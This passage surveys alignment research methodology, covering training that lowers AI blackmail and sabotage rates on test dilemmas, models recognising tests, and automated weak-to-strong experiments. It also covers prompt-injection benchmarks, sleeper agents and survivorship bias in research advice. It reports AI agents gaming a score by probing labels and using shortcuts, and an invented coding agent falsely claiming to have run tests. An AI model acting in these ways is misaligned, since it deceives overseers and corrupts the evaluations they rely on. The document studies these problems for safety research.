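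They first tried the obvious approach, training on tens of millions of tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Millions of tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI in a similar dilemma behaves well | 30 | 15% |
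| The same, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

Every example in the 30-million-token set without explanations showed an AI resisting almost the same temptation as in the test, but training on it lowered the rate by only a third. Examples that included the reasons worked much better. To produce them, the researchers gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions about openness and respecting rules, then deleted those instructions before training.

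The advice examples were much less like the test, because the person had the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. They matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for it, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Separate automated audits showed how misleading these numbers could be. Training on test-like dilemmas lowered the test score for misbehaviour but didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audits, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic had also used the test-like dilemmas to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had tracked only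 the blackmail rate, it would have thought the problem was solved and lost its best way of detecting that it wasn't.

Documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. In one experiment they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The audits are better evidence than the test scores, because the researchers tried many datasets and kept those that scored well on the test. But the audits cover a limited list of problems, and Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in situations nobody has tried. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on what documents they had trained on beforehand. Good examples of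 behaviour are therefore not enough to determine what a model will do in a new situation.

### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

Anthropic also picked an alignment problem with an unusually good metric, to see how far AI agents could get with it. The problem is a small version of one people may face later, supervising models more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a weak model provide the labels for training a stronger one. Their score was the "performance gap recovered":

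PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy (the baseline), s is the accuracy of the strong student it trained, and c is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels (the ceiling). If the teacher gets 60% right, the student 75% and the correctly trained student 80%, the PGR is 0.75. The researchers could calculate the PGR because they had the correct labels. Nobody could calculate c for a task on which people can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

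Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset about which of two chat replies people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, which gave them far more time to try things than the two people had, and cost about $18,000. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which turned the test set into validation data and probably inflated the 0.97.

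The gains transferred only in part. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They tested only one idea and used a very simple way of eliciting the model's preferences, so a better attempt might succeed.

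The agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected. Testing on different data, the usual safeguard, isn't enough, because shortcuts from mathematics and coding also worked on problems that Wen and colleagues had set aside.

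One remedy is to optimize several metrics at once. Chen and colleagues scored each method by the geometric mean of its results on three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also forbade training on benchmark data. Their best methods did well on an unseen benchmark and made the models safer in almost all the audits, in which another AI talked with the model for up to five turns.

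When agents optimized just one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On three others it closed −11.9%, 2.0% and 69.4%. A researcher who checked only the last would have thought the method transferred well.

Further optimization also added little in the audits. On prompt injection, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method in the middle of the leaderboard 2.5 and the top method 2.1. On deception, the middle method did as well as the top one. Only four methods were audited for each problem, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests spending less time on the last few points of a benchmark and more on a different kind of test. Chen and colleagues caution that all their measures are still proxies for how a deployed model behaves, and that they didn't check whether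 the gains survive extensive further training.

### The dispute over iteration

Perez favours quick experiments partly because he thinks many areas of alignment have too few of them, where people discuss a problem for a while but nobody turns it into an experiment. He makes an exception for work that depends on clarifying a concept first.

Nanda uses proxy tasks to check fast work. For example, if the long-term goal is to make future models believe they aren't being tested, his team looks for a version of that task to try on today's models. He limits curiosity-driven work to about two weeks. Without a concrete task, he argues, researchers easily fool themselves, and even a true insight may turn out to be useless. He says the older ambition of near-complete understanding of a network contributed nothing to the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where subtracting one simple difference was enough.

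Researchers who still want a near-complete account of a network can reply that a proxy task tests only for problems somebody has already imagined. Anthropic knew which difference to look for because it suspected that the model recognized tests. A near-complete account would be most valuable for a problem that nobody suspects and that doesn't show in behaviour. Nanda partly concedes this point, since he found sparse autoencoders good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, though simpler tools beat them when he knew what he was looking for. These researchers can also object that two weeks is very little time for basic science, but they still need some way to tell partial progress from none.

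John Wentworth goes further in his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, arguing that if people can see alignment problems and fix them by trial and error, they will probably do so and things will turn out well. In his view, disasters happen when people can't notice a problem or don't get another try, so research aimed at preventing them should concentrate on those cases.

Bowkis and colleagues make a similar case for research done by AI agents. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after new experiments and a better theory. Alignment researchers might not have time to correct their mistakes, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Agents trained to win human approval would make the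 problem worse, because the errors left in their work would tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

This is a strong argument against relying on iteration alone, but it gives little reason to abandon iteration. Research can reveal problems that people couldn't see before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize tests, which hid how it might otherwise have behaved, until Anthropic's experiment used a quick, crude method to check. Kutasov and colleagues also think that a tendency to blackmail wouldn't yet be catastrophic at current levels of capability. If so, researchers can still learn from their mistakes, though Wentworth's worry applies in full to a system where a single mistake would be catastrophic.

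Paul Christiano's 2021 post *My research methodology* describes a method that doesn't require a dangerous model. Christiano proposes a way of training an AI, then looks for a plausible story in which that training produces a badly misaligned AI. If he finds one, he changes the proposal and looks again. For example, rewarding a model whenever a reviewer approves of its report might teach it to write reports that hide mistakes well. A researcher can see this problem without a benchmark score, and a perfect score from the same reviewers wouldn't rule it out. The method resembles Steinhardt's habit of trying to prove that an approach can't work, and MAIA puts the post on the same reading list as Schulman's and Steinhardt's advice.

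The method rejects some proposals that would have worked, because a story about how a proposal could fail only has to be plausible. Failing to find such a story is weak evidence of safety, since it may only reflect a lack of imagination. So the method is better for choosing what to test than for declaring something safe.

How far people can check such arguments is a question that Joe Carlsmith takes up in an essay on automating alignment research. He distinguishes three kinds of work by how people judge it:

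- "Number go up" work has a clear metric, such as the PGR.
- Work like ordinary science needs judgment about whether an experiment was sound and what it means, but further experiments can test the interpretation.
- Conceptual work, including some threat models and overall safety strategies, has no such test. People can only think and argue about it.

People have a good record of judging ordinary science but a much weaker record of judging conceptual questions. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research resembles ordinary science and is therefore suitable for automation. Researchers could then use the automated work to improve their methods for checking the rest. He accepts that the final case for a system's safety is partly conceptual, and this step worries Bowkis and colleagues most. The two sides disagree mainly about whether good experiments can make that final judgment reliable enough.

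Researchers can make an alignment question more like ordinary science by deliberately creating the problem they want to study. In the "sleeper agents" project, the researchers trained hidden bad behaviour into a model, so they knew it was there and could measure whether safety training removed it. But a flaw created this way may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises by itself.

### The rules, adapted

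| Rule | What it assumes | Does it transfer? | How to adapt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the likeliest failure first | Someone can name ways to fail | Yes | Start with whether the proxy tracks the target, and look for a plausible story in which it doesn't |
| State the alternatives | Explanations predict different results | Yes | Always include test recognition, greater ability and refusing or saying less |
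| Read the outputs | Problems show in the text | Mostly | Look for signs that the model noticed the test, and read successes too |
| Beat a simple baseline | A higher score is better | Partly | Compare on a separate audit as well, with models of similar ability |
| Measure a ceiling | Someone has the right answers | Only where the truth is known | Plant a flaw, or use tasks that people can check |
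| Iterate quickly | Feedback is correct and mistakes are cheap | For visible, harmless failures | Optimize several measures, and keep one kind of test out of the loop |
| Distrust surprising results | Researchers know what to expect | Yes, but it isn't enough | Check perfect safety scores as hard as alarming ones |
| Follow anomalies | A follow-up test is cheap | Yes | Limit the time, then look for a task that shows whether the finding is useful |

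Suppose the leaf student's next project is about a coding agent that sometimes says it ran tests when it didn't. She wants its reports to be honest when nobody checks them. As a proxy, she gives it 300 tasks with a broken testing tool and counts false claims to have run the tests. The untrained agent makes them in 30% of tasks. (All the results here are invented.)

The most likely failure is that her proxy measures something else, so she reads 50 transcripts before training anything. In 20 of them, the agent remarks that the broken tool looks staged. She rebuilds the tasks from records of accidental tool failures, and the remarks nearly disappear. The agent could still recognize that the tasks are staged without saying so, but she has removed the most obvious clue. The rate of false claims stays near 30%.

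Next she lists other ways the number could fall. The agent might stop reporting on its work, so she also counts true reports on tasks where the tool works. Then she sets up a second test, in which the agent can't open a file and may claim to have read it. She won't use this test to choose training data. Her baseline is one line added to the prompt, telling the agent to report only what it did.

| Version | False claims about tests | False claims about files |
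|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30% | 28% |
| One-line instruction | 12% | 22% |
| Trained on cases like the first test | 2% | 27% |
| Trained to advise people on honest reporting | 5% | 14% |

She keeps the version trained on advice, which beats the one-line instruction by 8 points on the second test, or about 2.6 standard errors with 300 tasks for each version. It makes true reports as often as before, so it hasn't just started reporting less. The version trained on cases like the test looks best in the first column, but on the second test it does no better than the untrained agent and worse than the instruction.

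She has a ceiling for these tasks because the computer's logs record exactly which tests ran and which files were opened, but she has none for a claim such as "this design is safe", which no log can confirm. To learn how much she would miss when reading transcripts, she asks a colleague to train ten copies of the agent to lie under conditions the colleague doesn't reveal. She catches six. With only ten copies, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so finding no problem in her own agent would be weak evidence that it has none.

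In the paper, she can claim that her training reduced two kinds of false report in one agent, including a kind she hadn't trained on, but not that the agent is honest. If she uses the file test to choose the next round of training data, she will need a new test that hasn't influenced her choices.

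## Judging how much evidence stands behind the advice

Most of the advice the leaf student has followed comes from people whose research went very well. Their success is a good reason to read them, but their experience is hard to learn from because people who did the same things and failed seldom write guides. The error of learning only from those who succeeded is called survivorship bias.

### What the stars have in common

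Suppose 1,000 equally talented researchers start their careers. Half of them persist on one hard goal, and half switch whenever they get stuck. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Persist | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Become stars | 20 (4%) | 5 (1%) |
| Have ordinary careers | 180 (36%) | 445 (89%) |
| Fail and leave | 300 (60%) | 50 (10%) |

Persisting makes a student four times as likely to become a star, but also six times as likely to fail. If she studies the 25 stars, she finds that 20 of them persisted and concludes that she should too. She can't study the 350 failures, 300 of whom also persisted.

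Talking to ordinary researchers as well as stars doesn't solve the problem, because those who failed have left the field. Among the 650 people who remain, one in 10 of those who persisted is a star, compared with one in 90 of those who switched. Persisting therefore seems to make stardom nine times as likely, when it really makes it four times as likely.

Whether she should persist depends on how much she values stardom. If a failed career is worth 0, an ordinary one 1 and a star's career S, persisting is worth 0.04S + 0.36 and switching 0.01S + 0.89. Persisting is better only if a star's career is worth more than about 18 ordinary ones. A funder who supports hundreds of people and wants a few breakthroughs may value a star that highly, but a student with one career may not.

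In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell, who studies organizations, describes the same problem in business advice. He shows that a risky practice can seem to help among surviving companies even if it makes no difference on average. Suppose half of the bold companies score 10 and half score 0, while every cautious company scores 5. Both groups average 5, but once the companies that scored 0 go bankrupt, the bold survivors average 10. For the same reason, concentrating resources on a few bets, as a researcher does by persisting on one goal, looks better than it is.

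Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell had the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support from sceptics. Denrell thought people would also need these qualities "in order to fail spectacularly". He adds that people call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it didn't, so even someone who interviews people who failed may get a distorted story.

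Some of the advice is much less exposed to this bias than Schulman's story about Atari. Karpathy's warning about silent bugs doesn't depend on his career, because anyone can test it by introducing a bug and watching what happens.

### Advice from top performers

The best researchers may not give the best advice. *Tips From the Top* (2022), by David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, tested whether top performers give better advice in a series of studies with 8,693 participants. In one study, 100 people played six one-minute rounds of a word game and wrote advice for later players. Another 2,085 people then played, and some of them received advice from a randomly chosen adviser after the first round. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others. Recipients thought the best players' advice had helped more, even though they didn't know how well their advisers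 had played.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice* describes a similar result for darts. It also reports that two assistants rated the advice on seven properties, such as how articulate and authoritative it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice, but that number did not correlate with how much the advice helped. Levari and colleagues suggest that skilled players may no longer notice the basics they rely on, may explain themselves badly, or may give more tips than anyone can use.

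Playing a word game is very different from doing research. Young (2022) points out in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice* that people with more time might have benefited from the longer advice. The studies also tested advice on how to do something rather than what to do. A famous researcher may explain her methods badly and still be right that a certain problem deserves a year of work. The advisers had played only six rounds, whereas someone like Nanda has mentored dozens of people. The studies are a good reason not to trust a guide just because it is long or its author is famous, but they don't show that the guides are wrong.

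### Picking the better idea

Much of the advice relies on judgment, so it matters whether experienced researchers have good judgment. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether experts could tell which of two ideas would work better. They took pairs of methods that a published paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, and counted the method that won on more benchmarks as better. The test used 45 pairs across five topics, such as reasoning and alignment. Five researchers per topic read descriptions of both methods in each pair and predicted the winner. These researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, and 68% of them had published on their topic. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance.

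With so few pairs, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, but the study's other figures don't show any skill. The experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which is weak evidence of a shared view. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because at least three of the five are always in it. Wen and colleagues also report 60% accuracy for the best expert on each topic, but they picked those experts using the same 45 pairs. If every topic had nine pairs, the best of five coin tossers would average about 69%.

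The researchers also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right and 77% of the full set of 1,585, whereas before training it did about as well as chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports 67.5% on test pairs from the same project with a much smaller trained model. The descriptions therefore contain clues that the experts missed. The experts often picked the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one, which is some support for trying simple methods first.

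There are several reasons not to conclude that experts have no judgment:

- The 45 pairs were probably harder than average, since the trained model did worse on them than on the full set.
- Mule and colleagues object that a majority vote over benchmarks can blur the result. An idea that wins narrowly on three benchmarks and loses badly on two counts as better.
- Every idea had been good enough to appear in a paper, so the experts had no chance to reject the hopeless ones, which may be easier to spot.
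- The experts could only read. In real research they could have spent a day trying both ideas.

If experts can't pick the winner by reading, the advice to run a quick trial becomes more valuable.

AI safety researchers often can't measure whether an idea worked, so they have to compare opinions. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher in one pair and a researcher in the other agreed on which of two proposals was better.

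| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The reported rise in agreement from 53% to 68% reflects both discussion and the exclusion of less confident judgments, which removed more than four fifths of the comparisons. Discussion alone didn't raise overall agreement, but it may have helped people recognise which of their opinions were sound. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the conversation seems to have added something. This is thin evidence, however. In Baig and colleagues' results for each person, one researcher supplied 30 of the 58 confident preferences, and that researcher's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%.

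*TASTE* kept only pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores, which left 92 pairs and an estimated human agreement of 77%. The best AI model matched 60% of the human preferences. In a comment on an online summary, one reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and argued that this was too little for a considered opinion. Another objected that the researchers could discuss their judgments and the models couldn't. The reply was that it might indeed be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

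A more basic limit is that nobody carried out the proposals, so researchers might agree because they can recognise good work or because they share the same fashions. Other tests of taste have the same weakness. In 61.1% of 95 choices in a pilot for *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), ten people picked the direction that a paper's authors had recommended, but those authors could have been wrong. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored AI proposals by how closely they matched what a research community published the following year. Experts who didn't know the source gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no published paper, which suggests that the measure captures more than fashion, though those experts may share the community's tastes.

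An AI model sorted 129 disagreements from the *TASTE* discussions by cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. About a third came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing about earlier work, and a conversation can often resolve these. When the student shows colleagues her two-page plan, she should ask how confident they are and give little weight to a lukewarm opinion.

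### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured results instead of opinions. It set eight AI research tasks, each with a clear score, and gave every participant up to 40 hours of computing on one GPU. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the best expert attempt became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as this standard, which roughly means it needed 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because the results varied so much between tasks.

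The transcripts contain some evidence about the advice itself. In the strongest human attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Experts also typically changed one thing per experiment. Both habits are standard advice, but the transcripts don't show that they caused the good results.

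Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed and often combined several training runs in one experiment. On the seven tasks it did not refuse, it was 1.68 times as efficient as the experts, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81. Someone can apparently break both rules and do about as well as the best expert, at least when the score is reliable. Scores on these tasks had unusually little noise, so measuring that noise may have mattered less than it would for the leaf student.

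A clear score may matter a great deal. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never tried the tasks with the scoring method hidden, so nobody knows how much their efficiency would have fallen.

*TasteVal* also doesn't test choosing a problem or deciding whether to abandon it. The researchers had a model classify 540 AI submissions, and none contained a newly invented component. None of the human submissions did either. The result therefore concerns skill at combining and adjusting known methods.

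None of these studies directly tests a heuristic by giving it to some participants at random and withholding it from the rest. Such a test is now affordable with AI models as participants. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, so 48 runs with an instruction to measure the noise first and 48 without it would cost about $27,000. The result might not hold for people, but it would be better evidence than anything in the guides.

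### How well supported each rule is

Some rules, such as the ordering rule, follow from stated assumptions. Others have support from studies of errors, such as the work on under-tuned baselines. The rest depend mainly on what experienced people say has worked for them or their students.

| Advice | Main support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Do first what is most likely to fail per day of work | Derivation | Good estimates, and parts that fail independently |
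| Shorten each experiment | Derivation | Evidence that the short version answers the same question |
| Test variants on the same examples | Derivation | Little, if the examples are representative |
| Distrust surprising results | Derivation, and studies of errors | Real error rates in machine learning |
| Tune the baseline as hard as the new method | Studies of errors | How much tuning is worth its cost |
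| Read the data and the outputs | Studies of errors | How much time it saves overall |
| Write the null result's abstract in advance | Studies of errors, mostly in psychology | A comparable study in machine learning |
| Start from a goal | Testimony | Careers of people who did so and failed |
| Persist longer, or switch sooner | Testimony | What would have happened otherwise |
| Read a lot, or read little | Testimony, with indirect studies | A test that varies only the reading |
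| Follow up anomalies | Testimony and famous cases | A count of the ones that led nowhere |

A derivation is only as reliable as its assumptions. Studies of errors show that people who skip a check often get things wrong, but they don't show that someone who does every check will produce more good research, because checking takes time that could go to other work.

The evidence behind the advice is weakest for the largest decisions. A researcher chooses a baseline every few weeks and soon sees the consequences, but she chooses a problem perhaps once a year, may wait several more years to learn whether it mattered, and never sees how the alternative would have turned out. For decisions like this, she may have to rely on other researchers' testimony.

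### In defence of testimony

Testimony is better evidence than the example of the 25 stars suggests, because supervisors see failures that their readers don't. Nanda's remark that beginners get stuck because they lack a clear hypothesis comes from watching them. If a mentor sees the same fault in 20 of 50 students, the true share among similar students is probably between 28% and 54%, which is high enough to justify a warning.

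A mentor has better evidence about what goes wrong than about what fixes it. Students who improve after hearing the advice might have improved with practice anyway. Steinhardt's account of his own progress has a similar problem, because people who change their habits at an unusually bad time tend to do better afterwards whatever they change.

Advice can also be useful without being true for everyone. Suppose 70% of students give up too early and 30% persist too long. Telling all of them to persist saves three weeks for each student in the first group and wastes four weeks for each student in the second. Students gain 0.9 weeks on average, although the advice is bad for 30% of them. Schulman and Perez can therefore both be right if Schulman's readers mostly quit too early and Perez's mostly persist too long.

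The student knows more about her own faults than either of them does. Before following a rule, she can ask which mistake it is meant to correct and check her records for signs of it, such as the half-finished projects Schulman warns about. She should be most careful with advice she enjoys hearing, since a stubborn person will like being told to persist.

### Testing advice on yourself

She can test her own judgment by recording predictions. Before each experiment, she writes down what would count as success and how likely she thinks it is. After 40 experiments, she calculates her Brier score:

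B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of experiments, pᵢ is the probability she gave, and oᵢ is 1 if the experiment succeeded and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If 40% of her experiments succeed, someone who always predicts 40% will score 0.24, so her predictions improve on simply guessing her average success rate only if she scores below 0.24.

She should also check each level of confidence separately. Suppose she gave 20 experiments an 80% chance of success and 11 succeeded. If the true chance were 80%, she would see 11 or fewer successes only about 1% of the time. She is overconfident, and until she has more data she should treat her 80% as closer to 55%.

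Noting beforehand how predictable each result seems also helps. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts in the natural sciences predicted only about 20% of experimental results correctly, but they were right 80% of the time on questions they had judged predictable and 5% of the time on those they had judged impossible to predict. A researcher who judges predictability this well can skip some experiments whose results she can foresee.

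She can compare her prediction with an AI model's. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), predictions from the best of five models, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in results. All five underestimated the size of the changes, so a forecast of "almost no effect" is a weak reason to skip an experiment that is easy to run.

Results from her own experiments arrive slowly, but she can also practise by guessing which of two published methods won before she looks at the results. A hundred guesses would measure her accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. If she is no better than chance, she should rely less on her first impressions and more on quick trials. The jump in GPT-4.1's accuracy after training on 6,000 examples suggests that feedback on many results can teach this skill, though she will have far fewer examples.

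Testing a rule is harder than testing her judgment. When she gets stuck on a small problem, she could toss a coin to decide whether to spend two more hours on it or try something else, then record whether she has solved it by the end of the next day. Without the coin, she would persist mainly on the problems that looked promising, which would bias the comparison. If the true success rates of the two choices are 50% and 30%, she needs about 90 cases of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She might collect that many small problems in a year or two, but she could never collect that many whole projects.

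A training programme could do it for projects by recording what its researchers decide and following all of them, including those who leave. Suppose it randomly advised 50 researchers to persist and 50 to switch, and they all complied. At the invented rates above, the first group would produce about two stars and the second perhaps one, a difference too small to learn anything from. But the first group would also have about 30 failures and the second about 5, so the programme could measure how much persisting raises the risk of failure long before it could tell whether persisting produces more stars.
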